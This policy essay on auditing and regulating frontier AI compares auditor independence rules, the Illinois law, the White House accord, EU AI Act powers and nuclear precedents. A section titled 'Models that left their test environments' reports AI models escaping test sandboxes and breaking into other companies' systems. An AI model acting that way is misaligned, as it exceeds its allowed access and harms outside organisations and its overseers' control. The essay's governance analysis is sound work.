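Auditors may also want to sell developers other services, such as help with designing safeguards. This work can teach an auditor a lot about the safeguards, and a small evaluation company may need the income. But the auditor would later be judging its own advice, and the consulting contract might be worth more than the audit, as it was at Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The EU's Digital Services Act bars auditors of large online platforms from selling those platforms related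 services for a year before and after the audit.

A similar ban for AI would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people, at least for a while. It would also have to cover benefits other than consulting fees, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for free computing power, research partnerships or future jobs has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Four ways to organise AI audits

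The quickest arrangement is for developers to hire their own auditors. Developers can try different methods, and evaluators can gain experience before any law exists. METR and OpenAI's four assessors work roughly this way today, although some evaluators take no fee. However, a developer can end or narrow the relationship. Evaluators can partly protect themselves with a contract that guarantees their right to publish, but it eventually expires.

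In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that licensed private regulators compete for developers' business. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum level of some harm, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or better ways to check safety, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the targets. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which one of these regulators would oversee.

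The proposal makes good use of private expertise, and competing bodies might improve their methods faster than a government agency. But licensed private auditors also competed for clients under Gujarat's old system, largely on price and leniency. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the government to prevent this by watching results. That could work for common harms such as fraud, where a lenient body's clients would soon have visibly worse records. It would work badly for a catastrophe that happens at most once, because even lenient bodies would have perfect records until it happened.

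State evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't depend on developers for business. Their staff can hold security clearances and compare a developer's claims with secret information about attackers. However, governments often struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and ministers who want AI investment may press an evaluator to be lenient. The government could replace a bad private evaluator, but it would usually have to fix a bad state evaluator itself.

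Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend a mix of public and private auditors. They compared nine auditing systems, including aviation, medical software, accounting and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify or the audit involved secrets. Private auditors did more where there was a lot of standardised work.

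Under one proposal for AI, public bodies would take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to cause serious harm. Private firms under public oversight could check company governance, most security practices and results on standard tests. For example, a state evaluator would examine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, while an accounting firm would check that the right executive had approved the model's release.

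This division seems sensible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Stein and colleagues described who audits each industry but did not measure whether the audits worked. Some of their classifications are also debatable. For example, they count aviation as a field with heavy public involvement, although the FAA delegates most of its certification work.

One paper estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The estimate scales the staff of other regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, which gives 600 to 900 people based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. The paper acknowledges that industry size may be a poor guide to the number of audits, because a large company with one model may need less auditing than a small one with ten.

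### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

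Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must show that it is competent and has experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

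These protections are useful, but they leave the main conflict in place. The developer can change auditors every year without giving a reason. The audit provisions require no licence, rotation or recheck of the auditor's work, and they don't expressly ban consulting. A large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but a developer's lawyers could argue that the phrase means owning shares.

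The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial audits but hardly at all for AI safety. It has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a determined auditor could go beyond checking procedures and examine whether the published risk assessment is misleading. A cautious auditor could check only that the document exists, and would be more likely to keep the client.

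| Choice | Gujarat experiment | US financial audits | Illinois, from 2028 | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the auditor? | Researchers, at random | Independent directors | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The company | The developer, whatever the result | The developer |
| Who licenses the auditor? | The pollution regulator | State boards; the PCAOB registers firms | Nobody, but the auditor must be competent | Nobody |
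| Who rechecks the work? | Independent engineers | The PCAOB | Not specified | Not specified |
| How often do auditors rotate? | Three-year limit from the old rules | Lead partner after five years | Not specified | Not specified |
| May they sell other services? | No new rule | Many banned | No express ban | Not specified |

Illinois could fix some of this without replacing its law. According to Levi and colleagues, the state can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. An amendment could let it collect audit fees the same way and pay auditors from the pool. The state could also require developers to keep the same auditor for three years unless it approves a change, which would make it harder for a developer to punish an auditor for a strict report.

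### Proposals in California, Virginia and Congress

Two California bills from 2025 address parts of the problem that Illinois left open. SB 813, as introduced, resembled Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and could remove one that lost its independence from the industry. Certification would give a developer some legal protection. Developers would choose whether to seek certification and from which body, so the Attorney General would have to watch closely for lenient certifiers.

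AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct. A public register with a complaints process is much weaker than inspection, but the state would at least know who is doing the audits. The two bills could complement each other, since neither a register nor a certificate is much use on its own.

Virginia legislators considered outside verification in HB 797, and news of another proposal, the California Assure Act, appeared on 7 December 2026. The questions in the table apply to both. A bill that requires only an "independent audit" leaves the developer to answer most of those questions.

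Illinois lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state rules, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois audits. A federal bill such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore qualify only if its audit terms met that standard. Because the Illinois terms do not cover rechecks or rotation, a federal law could match them and still leave auditors unsupervised.

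### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

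In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. They set no date for completing the audits.

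Each company will hire its auditor a month before its internal standards are due. The auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it.

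President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could recheck a sample of audits if it had expert staff and access to the auditors' files. Without staff, its members could do little more than read the auditors' summaries.

### Too few qualified auditors

Strict rules on independence will have little effect if nobody who meets them can do the work. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Suppose ten developers each need audits of four threats, with twelve people working on each for three months. That would take 120 people working full-time all year:

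10 × 4 × 12 × 1/4 = 120

AI risk auditing needs few people compared with accounting, but they must understand both frontier AI and the threat in question. Many people with that knowledge work for developers or hope to. A two-year ban on auditing a former employer would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the supply of auditors. Few of the specialists SaferAI invited to help with its cyberattack model agreed, even though that was a much smaller job than auditing.

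AI safety evaluators may also lack ordinary auditing skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to assess internal controls and evidence, and neither skill replaces the other. The obvious answer is a mixed team, in which accountants could handle records and conflicts of interest, leaving the few AI specialists free to examine the assumptions that most affect the risk estimate.

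Illinois gave auditors about eighteen months to prepare, which is enough to train some people and run trial audits. The accord's signatories gave themselves less than a month from the announcement to hire auditors, so they will probably turn to evaluators they already know or to large consulting firms. Either may do good work, but a hiring deadline encourages a company to choose whoever is available. A deadline for a finished audit of stated quality would have been more useful.

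Regulators could start with the developers and risks that matter most, as Stein and colleagues recommend, and extend the audits to others as more auditors qualify. In the meantime, leaving some risks openly unaudited would be better than having unqualified people approve them.

### When an audit reassures people wrongly

A weak audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. Suppose that one developer in five has a seriously flawed risk model. A good auditor approves 95% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones. If it approves a model, the chance that the model is flawed falls from 20% to 5%:

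(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

A weak auditor also approves 95% of sound models, but it approves 90% of flawed ones too. The chance of a flaw after its approval is still about 19%, so the approval is almost uninformative. A customer or regulator who can't tell the two auditors apart may treat a 19% chance of a flaw as if it were 5%, and drop other precautions.

Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report on a narrow set of controls as approval of the whole system. Even a careful auditor may not be able to give much assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they could arise.

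Early audits are still useful despite these problems, because they can find skipped tests or misleading claims even when an auditor's approval would mean little, and because auditors need practice to improve. But a regulator shouldn't relax any other requirement because of an auditor's approval until it knows roughly how often that auditor misses serious flaws. Rechecks and planted errors are the most direct ways to find out.

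## The regulator's own analysis and the decision on release

Even after a good audit, somebody has to decide whether to release the AI model, and at present that is usually the developer. A regulator that wants a say can keep up to four jobs for itself: testing AI models, running its own risk model, approving or blocking releases, and ordering changes after release.

A regulator doesn't need all four. It can refuse a release without a risk model of its own if the developer's evidence is too weak. Having its own risk model, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors, is worth the cost mainly for risks that depend on secret or scattered information. Testing AI models costs less, but the regulator can only give advice unless it has the power to act on the results.

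### Licence, waiting period or later intervention

Under *prior licensing*, a developer can't release a model until the regulator approves it. Nuclear reactors and new aircraft designs already need this kind of approval. The case for licensing is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator can't recall the copies. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the regulator refuses the licence if the risk model is unconvincing.

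The regulator needs enough specialists to judge a complete risk model, and enough political support to refuse a valuable product. It may also become too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster it approved but rarely for a useful AI model it delayed. Licensing the release of an AI model does not control what the model does inside the company before then.

Under *notification with a waiting period*, the developer sends the regulator its risk model and may go ahead after a fixed time unless the regulator objects. American merger control works roughly like this. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and the agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information. Most mergers go through without a long investigation, so officials can concentrate on the few that look harmful. An AI regulator would need people who can tell within days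 which risk models deserve a closer look. But because developers may go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond, an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through with the rest.

With *intervention after release*, the developer decides when to release and the regulator can later demand changes or a recall. Nobody has to wait for approval, and the regulator can use evidence from real customers and attackers instead of forecasts. This works reasonably well for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can restrict within hours, but badly for downloadable models and for any catastrophe that would happen before the regulator noticed a problem.

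| | Prior licence | Waiting period | After release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens if the regulator does nothing? | The developer can't release | The release goes ahead when the wait ends | The model stays on the market |
| Who has to make the case? | The developer | The developer files first, then the regulator must find grounds to object | The regulator |
| Which skill matters most? | Judging a complete risk model | Sorting filings quickly | Detecting harm and proving a breach |
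| Where does it fit best? | Downloadable models and unfamiliar dangers | Frequent new versions of hosted models | Hosted models with modest risks |

Staffing may decide the matter in practice. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year. If four people spend a month on each filing during a waiting period, the regulator needs about 13 full-time reviewers. If a licence takes ten people three months, it needs 100:

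40 × 4 × 1/12 ≈ 13

40 × 10 × 3/12 = 100

A regulator could combine the three by requiring a waiting period for every frontier model, requiring a licence to publish the weights of the most capable ones, and keeping the power to intervene later in all cases. An outsider needs several weeks to review a developer's evidence and perhaps one to three months to reproduce its tests, so a 30-day wait would rarely be long enough to reproduce them unless the regulator started during development.

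### Median, mean or upper bound

Under any of these systems, the regulator has to compare an uncertain estimate with a single threshold. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk that its AI model causes a certain catastrophe. The median is 2 in 100,000, so the developer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be above or below that figure. The 90% range runs from 1 in a million to 4 in 10,000, which leaves a 5% chance that the risk is higher still. The threshold is 1 in 10,000.

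The estimate is *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. The top of the range is 20 times the median and the bottom is a twentieth of it. Because the high values are so much further from the median than the low ones, they pull the mean upwards. On a bell curve, the top of a 90% range lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. That gives the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, and then the mean:

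σ = ln(20) / 1.645 ≈ 1.82

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 0.00002 × 5.25 ≈ 0.000105

| Decision rule | Figure to compare with 1 in 10,000 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 2 in 100,000 | Passes, at a fifth of the limit |
| Mean | 1.05 in 10,000 | Fails by about 5% |
| Upper bound of the 90% range | 4 in 10,000 | Fails fourfold |

The median is a poor rule for catastrophes because it doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the upper half of the range. If the top of the range rose to 4 in 100, the median could stay the same. In this example there is about a 19% chance that the true risk exceeds the threshold, which the median doesn't show.

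The mean takes the high values into account. If a regulator approved 100 systems with this estimate, and such estimates were right on average, it should expect about one catastrophe per century. If it used the medians, it would expect one in 500 years. The NRC generally compares mean values with its limits on core damage frequency. But the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, which experts know least about. If the developer narrowed the range slightly, so that the top fell from 4 to 3.8 in 10,000, the mean would drop just below the threshold and the system would pass.

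To satisfy an upper-bound rule, the developer would have to cut the top of the range by three-quarters, which is much harder to do by adjusting a few inputs in its own favour. It would need safeguards that cut the risk to a quarter across the whole range, or research that narrowed the range to a factor of five on either side of the same median. But the rule also blocks systems that are safe but poorly understood, and it favours companies that can afford the research.

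The authority that sets the threshold should also decide whether it applies to the median or the upper bound of the risk estimate, because the threshold means little without that rule. With a range this wide, an upper-bound rule at 1 in 10,000 is equivalent to a median rule at 1 in 200,000. The authority should publish the rule, the width of the range and the method for combining experts' estimates before any developer builds a risk model. Once the results are known, each party can see which rule favours it, and the developer in this example would argue for the median.

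A sensible policy might be to use the mean for hosted models, which a developer can withdraw, and the upper bound for downloadable ones. The EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws don't specify any such rule.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union intervenes mainly after a model is released. Under the AI Act, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and entrusts the work to its AI Office (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). National regulators can ask the Commission to act. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

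The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate the AI model if those documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July. The Commission can request the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would record the evaluators' work. This power is valuable because a developer that could watch the tests might prepare its next model for them.

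The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule would count against METR and the other assessors now working with OpenAI.

If an evaluation raises a serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

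The July rules also allow something close to an emergency veto. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, so a high risk estimate would not be enough by itself. Developers set their own limits under the Code, and a developer with a lax limit could create a large risk without clearly breaking a rule. The Commission would then have to argue that the developer had failed in its general duty to reduce systemic risks.

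The EU unit that evaluates AI models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be enough for the hypothetical waiting period above, but not for the hypothetical licences.

### Models that left their test environments

The first serious test of these powers involves AI models that developers were evaluating. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported its own incidents the same month. In September, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the AI Act about an earlier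 incident in May.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know more about the incidents and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

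*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies may not have broken the Act, because it is unclear whether the Act covers research testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to the text in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market. On that reading, the Act does not cover an incident before release.

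The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a developer's duties on systemic risk run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) goes further, arguing that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases.

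The Act may cover some models involved in an incident but not others. Stan reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face case was OpenAI's flagship, and a research exemption is harder to claim for a model already on sale. But Andrš notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. If the Act covers the flagship but not the research model, a developer could reduce its legal exposure by doing its riskiest tests with models it doesn't sell.

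The Commission's view is better policy, whether or not a court accepts it. A model can harm outsiders as soon as it can reach their systems, even before its release. A new law could avoid the dispute by tying the first duties to what a model can do and what it can reach. For example, a developer might have to notify the regulator before giving a model with advanced hacking skills any route to the internet.

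Choosing a remedy is also difficult. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer facing a market restriction could reply that it had fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggested that regulators might require other measures, such as limits on internet access until the developer solves the safety problem. Such measures seem more useful than recalling a model the company has already retired, because they change how the developer tests the next one.

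### Voluntary access in the United States

The American government can see some models before release but has no general power to block their release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which may include operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking skills. The order expressly rules out using the framework as a basis for compulsory licensing.

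The result resembles a waiting period in which the regulator can't object. It covers only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify a model. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Government evaluators could often have reproduced a developer's tests in that time, but in 30 days they will mostly have to choose a few tests of their own.

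O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that the White House stressed it was not overseeing all new models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government punish companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic. A published threshold and decision rule would reduce that danger. In September the framework was still confidential, and advocacy organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the president to release it.

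The White House accord of September 2026 also leaves release decisions to the companies. Basu notes that it refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

### The American and British state evaluators

Two government bodies specialise in testing frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and their governments set them up without the power to block a release.

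Their work can still change a product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Developers have good reason to cooperate on problems like these, which they want to fix anyway, but much less reason if the evaluator might conclude that the model is too dangerous to sell.

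Congress allotted up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, whereas the British one reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The June order does not name CAISI but gives the director of its parent institute a consulting role. The NSA knows far more about attackers than CAISI does, but dividing the work this way could separate the people who judge cyber risks from those who test for other dangers.

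A legal right of access would free both bodies from having to stay on good terms with the companies they test. They could report to a regulator with the power to act, so they would not have to become regulators themselves.

### When someone has to redo the risk model

A risk model describes one version of an AI model, with certain safeguards and certain attackers. Any of these can change after release. A regime should therefore specify in advance which events require a new risk model, for example:

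- The developer adds tools, or lets the model work for longer, and its scores on dangerous tasks rise past a set level.
- Someone finds a reliable way around a safeguard that the risk estimate depends on.
- The model causes a serious incident, or nearly does.
- An important figure in the original risk model turns out to be false.
- Real events fall outside the predicted range.

The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. In the earlier example of attacks on large companies, the developer predicted 200 attacks a year with a 0.8% success rate, or an average of 1.6 successes a year. If that were right, the chance of five or more successes in a year would be about 2%. A regulator could therefore agree beforehand that five successes in a year would force a revision. It would not need to prove that AI had caused any particular attack, because the prediction covers all attacks. But victims often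 hide attacks, so the regulator would need a reporting duty or data from insurers to make the count reliable.

In Europe, several parties can prompt a new assessment. Signatories to the Code have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risk changes significantly, or if it based its decision on incomplete or misleading information. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a suspected risk, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act (Stieffatre, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). Employees can report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The American order contains no comparable procedure.

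The developer should have to start a revision, since it will usually see the evidence first. But the regulator needs the power to order one, because a revision can only hurt a developer whose current estimate is comfortably low. The order should set a deadline and a default consequence. For instance, a developer that misses the deadline could have to switch off the affected feature until it delivers the revision. Without a default, officials could receive an alarming new estimate and leave the product in use, as the FAA did after the first MAX crash.

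### Whether regulators know enough

Many people doubt that a regulator can judge frontier AI, partly because governments struggle to match developers' salaries. The US government launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, but it had taken on only ten people by late May 2026, according to Defense One. In Europe, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

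Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. A regulator that accepts those choices may check the calculations carefully and still miss the most important judgements, a problem that hiring alone would not solve. She proposes a public classification of such choices, so that developers would have to disclose them but could still choose freely.

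The broader objection has good replies. A regulator can see that a developer's evidence is weak without building a better risk model than the developer's. METR needed only a small team to find that Anthropic had sounded too sure about its research speed-up. Governments also know more about attackers. The size of the British institute suggests that a government can hire a reasonable number of technical staff if it decides to pay for them.

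Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. The AI Office's scientific panel has 60 members, who advise on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and is recruiting more staff. However, advisers can't replace permanent staff, because someone inside the office has to know what to ask them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but must get the resources, expertise and political backing to use them.

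Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Unlike METR's staff, these teams could have a legal right to stay, though they too should rotate.

The objection is convincing if the regulator has to build a complete risk model of every new release, but much weaker if the developer has to make its case and the regulator tests selected parts of it. With 36 people, the AI Office could pick the two or three assumptions that most affect each result, such as the 0.8% success rate or the share of attackers that the safeguards stop, and recalculate them from raw data.

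## Who gets to see the results

The AI Office can recalculate an assumption from raw data only if the developer hands over the data. Others also have good reasons to see a risk model, but few need all of it. A detailed model of an AI-assisted cyberattack shows which steps work and which safeguards fail, so an attacker would find it nearly as useful as a regulator would.

### What each audience needs

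The regulator has to decide whether a system can stay on the market, so it needs the full scenarios and the data behind the estimates that matter most. It also needs the results in a common format, or it can't add up the risk across developers.

An auditor needs most of the same material and more of its history. Test logs, rejected scenarios and earlier drafts can show whether the developer was trying to get a low figure. The auditor doesn't need other companies' data or secret intelligence about attackers.

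Other developers mainly need lessons from incidents. If criminals find a way around one company's safeguards, the same trick may work on its competitors' models within days. Competitors need to know what failed and how to fix it, but they don't need the first company's risk estimate or its training methods.

Most of the public couldn't use the raw data. They need the conclusion, how sure the developer is of it, what it depends on, and which dangers the developer left out. Independent researchers could use more detail, and a developer can publish its method for them without the sensitive figures.

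### Why developers withhold, and what it costs

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The case for withholding attack instructions is strong, because nobody can take them back after publication and most readers lose little without them. Commercial sensitivity is easier to abuse as a reason for secrecy, since a developer could apply the label to almost any embarrassing figure, including the share of harmful requests its safeguards miss.

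Legal privilege can also keep results from being shared. In the United States it protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, though not the underlying facts. After a data breach, companies often have their lawyers commission the technical investigation in the hope of keeping the findings out of court. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who do this work and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a full report. That is worse than redaction, because even the company's own engineers then lack the analysis. American banks can show privileged papers to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, and an AI law could offer developers the same protection.

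A less familiar reason for redaction is that the information could speed up rival developers. This is a safety concern if AI is already advancing too fast. But redacting the information also serves the developer's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

The main drawback of withholding results is that mistakes go uncorrected for longer, because fewer people can find them. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. If two evaluators disagree about a risk and neither can show the evidence, other researchers can't work out who is right or improve the method.

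### One scenario in four versions

A developer can reduce these drawbacks by writing several versions of the same report. In the earlier example of attacks on large companies, the AI model added $30 million a year to expected losses, and safeguards that stopped two-thirds of the assistance cut this to $10 million. The specialists' estimates put the added loss after safeguards between about $3 million and $30 million. Suppose testers then find that attackers can spread a request over several accounts, so the safeguards stop only a third of the assistance and the added loss is $20 million.

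| Audience | What its version contains |
| --- | --- |
| Public | The estimate of $10 million, its range, and a warning that the figure doubles if attackers get around the account checks |
| Other developers | The fact that spreading requests over several accounts works, and how to detect it |
| Auditor | Transcripts of the successful attempts, each specialist's estimate, the error rate of the account checks, and the rejected scenarios |
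| Regulator | Everything the auditor sees, plus the software flaws that the attackers used and the accounts under suspicion |

The developer should fix the weakness in account checks, or at least have a short deadline for fixing it, before telling the public that the checks can fail. After that, it has little reason to withhold the warning, which contains no instructions for getting around the checks.

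Limiting the detailed versions to a few readers also makes leaks less likely. If each organisation that holds a file has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, five holders create a risk of about 5%. Fifty holders create a risk of almost 40%:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Each shorter version of a report gives the developer another chance to mislead. Someone who has read the full report, such as the auditor, should certify that the public version reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence. Anthropic's August report would probably have failed this test, because its public version expressed more confidence about the research speed-up than the private one.

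### What the NRC publishes

Nuclear authorities have withheld risk studies for both good and bad reasons. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission decided not to publish an update of its first study of reactor accidents. The update had found that the consequences of an accident could be much worse than the original study estimated. The commission released the papers in 1973 under threat of legal action. The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in full in 1975. That study had serious faults, but outsiders were able to find them.

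After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC took its whole website offline and restored it in stages. In 2004 it closed its online library for another security review. It still publishes inspection reports, its general methods and most requests to change a licence, often with the plant's core damage frequency. But it withholds detailed plant models, including its own SPAR models, because they show which combinations of equipment a saboteur would have to disable.

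The NRC also splits the results of security inspections into tiers. It stopped publishing the results in 2004, but in 2006 it began releasing cover letters showing whether inspectors found a problem and whether it was worse than Green, so a neighbour can learn that a plant has a serious security weakness without learning where the weakness is.

The NRC kept too much secret about a factory in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes nuclear fuel for the US Navy. From 2004 it withheld almost all documents about the site. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked, and enough of it could have collected in one place to start a chain reaction. People living nearby found out more than a year later, when the NRC mentioned the leak in a report to Congress. The agency then relaxed the policy, which had protected military information but had also hidden an accident that a saboteur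 would have gained nothing from knowing about.

### Confidential ratings of nuclear plants

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium.

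Supporters argue that engineers speak more openly to INPO because their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees traced the peer pressure to a shared fear that an accident at one plant could ruin the whole industry. A federal appeals court accepted the need for confidentiality in 1992, when it let the NRC refuse a campaign group's request for reports that INPO had given the agency voluntarily.

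INPO's record is encouraging but mixed. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its oversight in those years and owners had their own financial reasons to keep plants running. INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left, which suggests that peer pressure needed the regulator's backing to work.

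INPO's reviewers also missed a major hazard at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspectors had missed it too.

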